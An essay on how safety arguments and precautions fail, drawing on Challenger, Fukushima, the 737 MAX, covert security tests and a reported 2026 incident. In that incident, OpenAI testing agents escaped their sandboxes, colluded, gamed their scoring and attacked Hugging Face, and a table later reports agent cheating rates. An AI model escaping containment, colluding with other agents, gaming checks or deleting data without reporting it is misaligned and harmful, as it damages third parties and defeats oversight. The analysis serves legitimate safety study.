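Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then

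P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the reported figure further would barely change the real risk. Even if a report called the catastrophe impossible, setting P(X|A) to zero, P(X) would still be about one in a million.

This correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. If the reported risk were 10%, the same chance of a flaw would change it by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

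### How often careful arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues start with retracted scientific papers. In a large database of biomedical research, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions were due to honest mistakes.

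"Probing the Improbable" divides a safety argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong roughly 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake could kill the patient. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. The 1999 strange-matter argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is more than a million times the reported risk.

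In 2007 one of the Large Hadron Collider's magnets broke apart in a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. According to Johnson, four engineering reviews had missed the mistake.

One dramatic case is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that the fallout overexposed an estimated 665 islanders to radiation and killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. They say the designers assumed it would do nothing, but it supplied most of the energy.

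Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this widespread explanation is wrong. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where they work and where the bomb was designed, show that lithium-7 added little to the explosion. Scientists at the rival Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in how materials under extreme conditions were modeled, and think the cause may never be known.

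Castle Bravo is still a good example of a failed calculation. Some of the world's best weapons physicists were wrong by a factor of two or more when lives depended on the answer, and for decades even insiders repeated a mistaken account of why. Ord argues that if they could get this wrong in 1954, they could have got the ignition calculation wrong in 1945, when they knew less. That is a fair reason for doubt, but the size of the error matters too. A mistake of a factor of two or three would have wiped out the 1.6 safety margin at 100 billion degrees, but this would not have mattered, because the bomb had 100 million times too little energy to reach that temperature.

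The other error rates also need careful interpretation. Many flawed papers reach true conclusions, and the rate of misplaced decimal points in hospitals is weak evidence of how often a calculation is wrong after several physicists have checked it. Retraction rates, on the other hand, don't count flaws that nobody has noticed. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems reasonable for a complicated safety argument, but it is a rough guess.

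### If the argument is flawed, how likely is the disaster?

P(X|not A) is even harder to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. The next table varies it while keeping the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
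| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues apply this to the LHC. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overconfident to assume so low a figure without a separate argument for it.

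For strange matter to destroy the Earth, it would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, colliders would have to produce it in negatively charged lumps, and the lumps would have to react readily with the atoms around them. If each of these has a 1 in 10 chance, independently of the others, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. These odds are invented, and the three conditions might not be independent, because one surprise about physics could make all of them more likely. Still, a flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument for RHIC, but the repaired argument put a lower upper limit on the risk than the original had.

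The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a report's "one in a billion" is unreliable than for replacing it with another number. Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported probability is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower. This is their response to the possible objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the report overstated the risk.

### Would the reasoning forbid everything?

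Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't rule out harmless activities such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a catastrophe, and that not dropping it is just as likely to cause one, so the two tiny risks cancel out.

This works for pencils, but it depends heavily on what counts as plausible. Anyone can invent a story in which a new machine ends the world. A sensible test is whether the danger follows from a theory that experts take seriously for other reasons. The collider black holes passed this test in 2001, because the theorists who predicted them were not trying to raise an alarm.

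Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should believe the report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### Independent arguments and opposed teams

A second safety argument helps if it would hold even when the first one fails. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If they are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when every available argument is flawed, adding the second argument cuts the risk from flawed reasoning from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion.

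This calculation is wrong if both arguments can fail for the same reason, as a reactor's backup generators can. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single mistake invalidates both, the risk is about one in 10 million, a hundred times higher than if they fail independently. Bethe's comparison with stars was valuable because it did not rely on Teller's estimates of how fast hot air loses energy. The three safety arguments in the 2008 collider study are also fairly independent, although the same two people wrote all of them.

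Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, looking for different theories that give the same answer, and checking whether the method correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. They also suggest dividing the experts into a blue team, which tries to assess the risk objectively, and a red team, which tries to show that the danger is real. The teams criticise each other's work over several rounds. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often make errors many times less likely.

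Ord thinks the Manhattan Project could have done this despite its secrecy. A red team could have made the strongest case against testing the bomb, and another group of physicists could have analysed the problem from scratch. Opposing teams are good at catching wishful thinking and arithmetic errors. They are less likely to catch a gap in the theory that everyone shares, as in Kelvin's time. A red team may also not try very hard if all its members want the experiment to go ahead.

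### Why AI is different

In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to follow Compton's supposed example by calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that his own calculation gave 90%.

There is no agreed theory from which to calculate the risk from AI. Teller and Bethe knew how nuclei repel each other and how hot gas radiates, so they could work out a limit on the danger from the bomb without measuring how nitrogen fuses. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the bomb's physicists understood the relevant laws, whereas AI developers don't know in similar detail what goes on inside their systems. There is no established law for predicting a model's aims from its training, or what a system far more capable than people could do. AI also has no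 equivalent of cosmic rays or stars, where the conditions physicists worried about have already occurred naturally many times.

Some comparisons between AI and the Manhattan Project are misleading. In a 2026 open letter on AI, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote that the project's scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* objects that the scientists had ruled out this danger before the test. Even if some doubt remained, they had a calculation showing an enormous safety margin, and AI companies have no comparable calculation.

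The formula also applies to AI, where it weakens both very low and very high estimates of risk. A company that claims a one in a million risk of catastrophe would need extraordinary confidence in its reasoning, and without a tested theory the chance of a flaw is surely much higher than 1 in 1,000. If Tegmark's argument for a 90% risk had a 50% chance of being flawed, and the risk were 10% in that case, the overall risk would be 50%. The chance of a flaw and the 10% risk are both invented, and people who disagree about AI would choose very different numbers.

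A company can have its reasoning checked even without a theory. It can pay a separate team to argue that a model is dangerous, give another team the same evidence without the first team's conclusions, and let outsiders see both analyses. This would expose many mistakes but wouldn't establish a bound on the risk, so someone would still have to decide whether to go ahead without one.

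## What accident investigations found

When a decision to go ahead ends in an accident, investigators can examine the memos, calculations and alarms that came before it. In each of the four accidents below, someone had seen signs of the danger, and at least one fairly quick precaution was available.

| Accident | What people knew | Quickest useful precaution | Its cost | Why nobody took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
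| Space shuttle Challenger, 1986 | Hot gas had damaged the booster seals, most reliably in cool weather | Wait for a warmer day | A short delay | Engineers could not prove that cold was dangerous |
| Fukushima nuclear plant, 2011 | A 2008 calculation gave a wave far above the plant's defences | Watertight doors and backup power on high ground | Much less than a sea wall | Managers doubted the earthquake forecast |
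| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | One aircraft had crashed, and the regulator expected more crashes without a repair | Ground the fleet | Months without several hundred aircraft | The regulator trusted pilots to cope |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Agents had repeatedly got around their isolation | Stop the tests | Delayed research | Staff did not grasp what the agents were doing together |

### The Challenger's seals

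Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. On 28 January 1986 one of these joints failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no evidence that any other part of the shuttle had contributed.

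Warnings about the booster joint that failed on Challenger began more than eight years before the accident. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although its designers had calculated that it would close. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, did not think this would cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall centre did. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Marshall engineers repeated the objection in memos in 1978 and 1979, and in the first they warned of "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo. In 1980 a review committee asked for test firings with the fuel at temperatures from 40 to 90°F (4 to 32°C). NASA answered that the tests it had done or scheduled were enough.

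On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. It was the worst damage ever found on a main seal in that type of joint, yet nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. Until December 1982, NASA classified the second O-ring as a backup for the first, even though the document containing this classification said the second ring might not seal. NASA then withdrew the classification but kept flying the shuttle. As the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

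Redesigning the joint would have taken time and money, and NASA had chosen Thiokol largely because it was cheap. After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint, and no shuttle flew for 32 months.

On the night before the launch, NASA could have taken a much cheaper precaution by waiting for warmer weather. The forecast was below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes a radio network's account of the conference call that followed. One NASA manager said he was "appalled" by the advice, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had also failed to inform senior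 shuttle officials about the hazard.

### What the temperature data implied

The engineers' case was weaker on paper than it should have been. Seven earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings, at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and those seven show no obvious pattern. The Commission plotted them once on their own and once together with the flights that had no damage. The second plot makes the connection with cold much clearer:

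| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 1 in 253. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between the coldest flights and the rest was chosen after seeing the results.

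Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a statistical model to the same 23 flights. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the expected launch temperature, and about 2% at 60°F. Valuing the seven lives at $10 million each and a replacement shuttle at about $1.7 billion puts the loss at nearly $1.8 billion, so reducing the risk by 11 percentage points by waiting for 60°F weather was worth around $195 million. A delay of a few days seems unlikely to have cost that much.

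The statistician Michael Lavine objected in 1991 that no shuttle had flown below 53°F, so any estimate for 31°F depends on the shape of curve the analyst chooses. He was right, and the 13% is only a rough estimate. But the lack of data about cold launches was a good reason to wait. NASA's managers treated it as a gap in the engineers' argument and in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe.

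### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and she rejected the popular story that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She attributed the launch decision to what she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers see something the design doesn't allow for, such as a scorched seal. They analyse it, find a reason to think the part will still work, and classify the damage as an acceptable risk. The next scorched seal is then expected and needs less explaining. Each step looks reasonable to the people taking it, but after several years they accept something they would have rejected at the start.

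This process can also use up a safety margin while people believe they still have one, as happened with the seals. When gas had burned a third of the way through an O-ring, NASA officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the ring to burn at all, so any burning meant something was wrong. Likewise, a bridge is not three times as strong as necessary if a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry without cracking.

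Vaughan's idea gained support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia was lost after a piece of insulating foam broke a hole in its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

Still, the idea is easy to apply too widely, because engineers often discover that something unexpected is harmless, and stopping work every time would be wasteful. The important difference is whether they understand the cause well enough to predict the worst case. NASA did not understand why some seals burned and others didn't, so a run of safe flights was weak evidence that the next one would be safe, particularly on a much colder day.

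### The sea wall at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant faced the Pacific, and its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had raised its estimate of the highest likely tsunami several times.

| | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Tsunami in the original design, 1960s | 3.1 metres |
| Tsunami the plant had to withstand from 2009 | 6.1 metres |
| Ground around the four reactors that flooded worst | 10 metres |
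| Highest water level in TEPCO's 2008 calculation | 15.7 metres |
| Flood level on 11 March 2011 | About 14 to 15 metres |

The 2008 calculation started from a 2002 forecast by a government earthquake panel, which said that a large, tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's east coast, including the stretch opposite Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers worked out what such an earthquake would do to the plant and told managers that a sea wall to protect the site would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars. In July 2008 the managers asked a committee of the civil engineering society to study the forecast, and left the plant as it was in the meantime. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

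The managers' reason for doing nothing was that no historical record showed such an earthquake off Fukushima. This was a poor reason, because a nuclear plant is supposed to be safe against events much rarer than a few centuries of records can reveal. The government panel had put the chance of such an earthquake in any one section of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. Even if the managers had thought there was only a 10% chance that the panel was right, the risk would have been about 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the American limit for core damage, if the resulting wave was high enough to flood the plant and wreck a reactor.

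It is less clear that a sea wall would have helped. If work had begun in July 2008 and taken four years, it would have finished more than a year too late. A wall designed around the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept the water out anyway. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims against the government, partly because the earthquake was much larger than the one in the forecast and sent water over the site from a different direction.

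Smaller measures were more promising. James Acton and Mark Hibbs argue in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that TEPCO could have protected the Fukushima Daiichi plant by moving backup power to higher ground and making the rooms with vital equipment watertight. Further down the coast, the owner of the Tokai plant had raised the wall around its cooling pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres in response to a new local tsunami estimate. The wave there was 5.4 metres high. Water got in through an unfinished section and knocked out one pump, but the other two kept their generators running.

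Japanese judges have disagreed about how much Tokyo Electric's executives should have done before the Fukushima accident. Criminal courts acquitted them, but in 2022 a civil court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages. An appeal court overturned that judgement in 2025. The courts mostly agreed about what the executives had been told, but differed on whether it was reliable enough to require action.

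### The regulator's estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the same fault and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep pilot training short, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required simulator sessions.

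In the weeks after the crash, the US regulator, the FAA, estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a repair, and ordered airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Its crew used part of the procedure but could not regain control.

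The estimate of 15 crashes covered decades of flying by a fleet that was mostly not built yet. If the fleet eventually had 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft were flying in the four months between the FAA's order and the second crash, so the estimate implied only about a 1 in 80 chance of a crash in that time.

That risk was acceptable on a plain cost-benefit comparison but not by aviation's own safety standard. A 1 in 80 chance of a crash killing about 190 people means 2.4 expected deaths, worth $24 million at the usual American figure of $10 million per death. Taking several hundred airliners out of service for four months would have cost far more. But at 3,000 flight hours a year, one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years is about 35 per billion hours, and the limit for a single kind of failure is 1 per billion. The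 FAA does tolerate some extra risk for a short time while a manufacturer prepares a repair.

More seriously, the estimate was probably much too low. By the time of the first crash, fewer than 250 of the aircraft had entered service, all within the previous 18 months. The fleet had therefore lost one aircraft in at most 375 aircraft-years, at least 25 times the rate the FAA's estimate implied. One crash is weak evidence, since it might have been very bad luck, but it should have made the FAA doubt its assumption that nearly all crews would handle the fault. At 25 times the estimated rate, the chance of a second crash within four months was roughly 1 in 4. The plain comparison would also have looked very different with 60 expected deaths, valued at $600 million.

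The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and others had done so. The US grounding lasted 20 months, mostly because investigators kept finding more work to do.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its newest models were at hacking. The models worked as agents, using computer tools on their own to complete a task. To see their full ability, the company switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products and relied on isolation instead. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent ran in a "sandbox", an enclosed computing environment that was supposed to keep it away from the company's other systems and prevent uncontrolled access to the internet. Monitoring tools were supposed to alert staff if anything went wrong.

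Both precautions failed. Agents got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out until a week later. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so only as a customer worried about its own data.

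By then the company had already missed several chances to act:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | No halt to the research |
| 27 June | A security alarm led staff to agents that were misusing an internal system | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of that system | OpenAI took it offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
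| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again by a new route | Nobody noticed in time |

Pausing the tests in late June would have delayed some research. OpenAI has not quantified the effect, but it later stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it could evidently have tolerated a pause. A less disruptive option was to let the filters alert staff without blocking the models. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

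OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages in early July. Staff fixed the faults they found as routine repairs and did not ask why so many agents were trying to get out. The company acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Outsiders have examined what the agents did more closely than why the precautions failed. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that helped each other to cheat on the test, some 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to learn how the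 test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. But Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and internal investigation. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself. It is quite unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable, but nobody independent has confirmed it the way the Commission did for Challenger.

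### The second escape

In August OpenAI announced stronger isolation and monitoring. On 20 September another agent in training, which was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web, got past the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

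The second assumption held up better than the first. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that the monitoring system detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the run still took two and a half hours. In July, detection had taken about a week, so the monitoring had clearly improved. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) concludes that the August measures were insufficient and adds that OpenAI had by then acknowledged dozens of other unauthorised actions by its agents, some affecting government websites.

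OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and added two independent barriers to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the new arrangements. According to 日本時事新聞, the company now trains these models without an internet connection, monitors everything they produce, and regularly has its strongest models try to break out. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if that system fails. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm during training.

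These measures address the failures of July and September, including the slow shutdown. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing this kind of training, though it describes full safety cases as something to work towards. The September escape is a reason to be cautious about any such document, because OpenAI already had a safety case and its main assumption was false.

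### Hindsight

All four stories are easier to tell now that the ending is known. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had turned out. Those people rated the outcome they had heard as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

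In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested for the same bias in a decision about a precaution. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a bridge operator in winter to reduce the risk of a flood, and 24% said yes. A second group saw much the same evidence but learned that the flood had happened, and 57% of them judged the city negligent for not paying.

The best protection against this bias is to rely on what people wrote before the accident. The 1977 O-ring report, TEPCO's 2008 calculation, the FAA's estimate and OpenAI's June alarm were all recorded beforehand. But an investigator looking for warnings will still pick out the ones that came true. On the morning of Challenger's launch, Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, warned that ice on the launch pad might damage it and said it could not guarantee a safe flight. NASA launched anyway. The ice played no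 part in the accident, and if the seals had held, hardly anyone would remember the warnings about either the ice or the seals.

Some organisations have acted on warnings that proved false. In 1976 the US government feared a deadly flu epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused a rare paralysing illness in roughly one person in 100,000. Acting on false warnings can kill people, as Japan's reactor shutdown did.

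Investigators who study only accidents can't tell how often a warning like Ray's is correct. The chart that showed only the damaged O-rings had the same flaw. Suppose an organisation gets 50 equally worrying warnings, and one of them precedes an accident that would cost $5 billion. Acting on all 50 is worthwhile only if the precautions cost less than $100 million each on average. With these invented numbers, waiting for a warmer day or pausing a test would easily be worthwhile, even though it would prove unnecessary 49 times out of 50, but a four-year construction project might not be. The strongest criticism of the decisions in these four cases is therefore that people turned down cheap or temporary precautions, and it holds even if nobody knew that the accident was coming.

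A fairer method is to compare organisations that faced the same danger. The 2011 tsunami struck several nuclear plants, including Onagawa, which was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and met a wave about 13 metres high. Its owner had studied old tsunamis and built the plant on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea. Onagawa's elevation and the raised wall at the Tokai plant suggest that protection against such a wave was practical, although the comparison covers only a few plants and luck played some part.

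### Are such accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these technologies interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow thought that adding safety devices could make matters worse, because each device adds new interactions. He believed society should give up such a technology if its accidents would do intolerable damage, as he thought nuclear power's would.

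Researchers at Berkeley took the opposite approach and studied organisations that do dangerous work but rarely have accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe US aircraft carriers, where jets land on a crowded deck at short intervals and much of the crew is young and changes often. They found that several people check each important step, that authority passes to whoever knows most when things get busy, and that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flying if something looks wrong. Later researchers stress that such organisations reward people who report small errors and treat those errors as evidence of larger problems.

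This research has the opposite problem to the accident investigations, because the researchers chose organisations that had succeeded. A good record may be partly luck, and it can hide near misses. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by searching the archives on American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident and seemed a model of reliability. He found many close calls. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. A wiring fault set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots there prepared to take off in aircraft armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

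Perrow's theory fits the four accidents less well. Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because engineers knew which part was weak and why it mattered. The same is true of Fukushima's low defences and the 737 MAX's single sensor. A duty to stop work like the sailor's would have helped in all three cases, provided that managers could not overrule it as Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

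The OpenAI incident is closer to the kind of accident Perrow described. Hundreds of agents combined their discoveries through a system meant for something else and moved from one step to the next within hours. Nobody had designed them to work together in that way. But staff had six weeks of warnings and could have stopped the tests, so the first escape doesn't show that such accidents are unavoidable. The September escape is better evidence for Perrow's view because it happened after the company had spent weeks looking for gaps.

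Aircraft carriers also took decades to reach their low accident rate. Crews refined their procedures and learned from many crashes that each killed a few people. AI models change within months, so their developers have much less time to learn from each one.

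## Direct tests of safeguards

An organisation can test a precaution before an accident happens by having people try to defeat it and counting how often they succeed.

### Undercover tests at US airports

In 2015 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security had auditors carry hidden mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. In one, an auditor set off an alarm, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

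The figure of 67 failures in 70 tests came from officials briefed on the results. The official summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), does not disclose even the number of tests. But the leaked figure is credible. According to Defense Daily, Roth told Congress that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had got very similar results from its own covert tests. If the 70 tests were a fair sample, the true failure rate was almost certainly between 88% and 99%.

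Inspector General Roth testified in *TSA* (2015) that the 2015 testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, and that the results were consistent across all eight airports. His testimony counts against the objection that the testers were unrealistically good. In 2013 the head of the TSA had called such testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screeners would do. Fishel and colleagues described the 2015 testers as specialist "Red Teams", but Roth's account is the better evidence because his office ran the tests.

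The tests show that the checkpoints, which missed 96% of weapons, were failing at their main task. That doesn't imply that terrorists will often bring down aircraft, because the remaining risk also depends on how many people try, whether the checkpoints deter them, and how well other precautions work, such as intelligence gathering and locked cockpit doors.

The department moved the TSA's acting head to another job, retrained screeners and changed procedures. When the inspector general's office repeated the tests in 2017, it again found weaknesses in staff, equipment and procedures. Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* quotes an unnamed source who was asked whether the failure rate was 80% and answered, "You are in the ballpark." That might be an improvement, but the figure is vague and the number of tests is unknown.

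The TSA was also slow to fix the weaknesses its tests found. House Oversight Democrats (2019) cite an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. By September 2018, the TSA had formally resolved none of the nine vulnerabilities its covert tests had identified since 2015. In some cases it took up to seven months just to decide which office should start work. The department later set deadlines, according to GAO (2019). Roth also told Congress that the TSA had invested over $550 million in screening checked baggage between two rounds of tests, with no improvement in the results.

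### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

In 1991 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a programme of mock attacks on nuclear power plants. In each exercise, a small team tried to get past the guards and reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core by destroying it. By the late 1990s the exercises had exposed significant weaknesses at 27 of 57 plants. David Orrick, who ran the programme, said that a real attack on those plants could have damaged the core and released radioactivity.

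The exercises were fairly easy tests of the plants' defences. The GAO reported in 2003 that owners knew the date months ahead and that some put extra guards on duty. The attackers often carried rubber guns and had no training in terrorist tactics. The defences were probably weaker on an ordinary night than the results suggest.

The NRC cancelled the programme in 1998, partly to save money, then restored it within months, after Orrick objected and newspapers reported the story. Since 2005 the law has required a mock attack at every plant at least once every three years. The NRC demanded stronger defences after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and the mock attackers now succeed at a small minority of plants. When they succeed, the owner must correct the problem, at least temporarily, before the inspectors leave.

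Some of this improvement could come from easier tests. In 2004 the industry hired Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded about half of the plants, to supply the attackers. Wackenhut had a motive to go easy on its own guards, though there is no proof that it did. In 2003, Wackenhut guards at Y-12, a government nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, defeated all four mock attacks in a test, even though a computer simulation had predicted that they would lose at least two. The Energy Department's inspector general found that two of the guards had seen the attack plans beforehand.

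### How often AI agents cheat

Tests of AI agents are much cheaper to repeat than a mock raid on a power station. They often test for reward hacking, in which an agent fools the check on its work or breaks the rules instead of doing the task properly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were reward hacking on a large scale.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For the tracker, researchers tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

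| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. The worst rates also seem avoidable, since other developers got much lower ones, as did Google with a different model.

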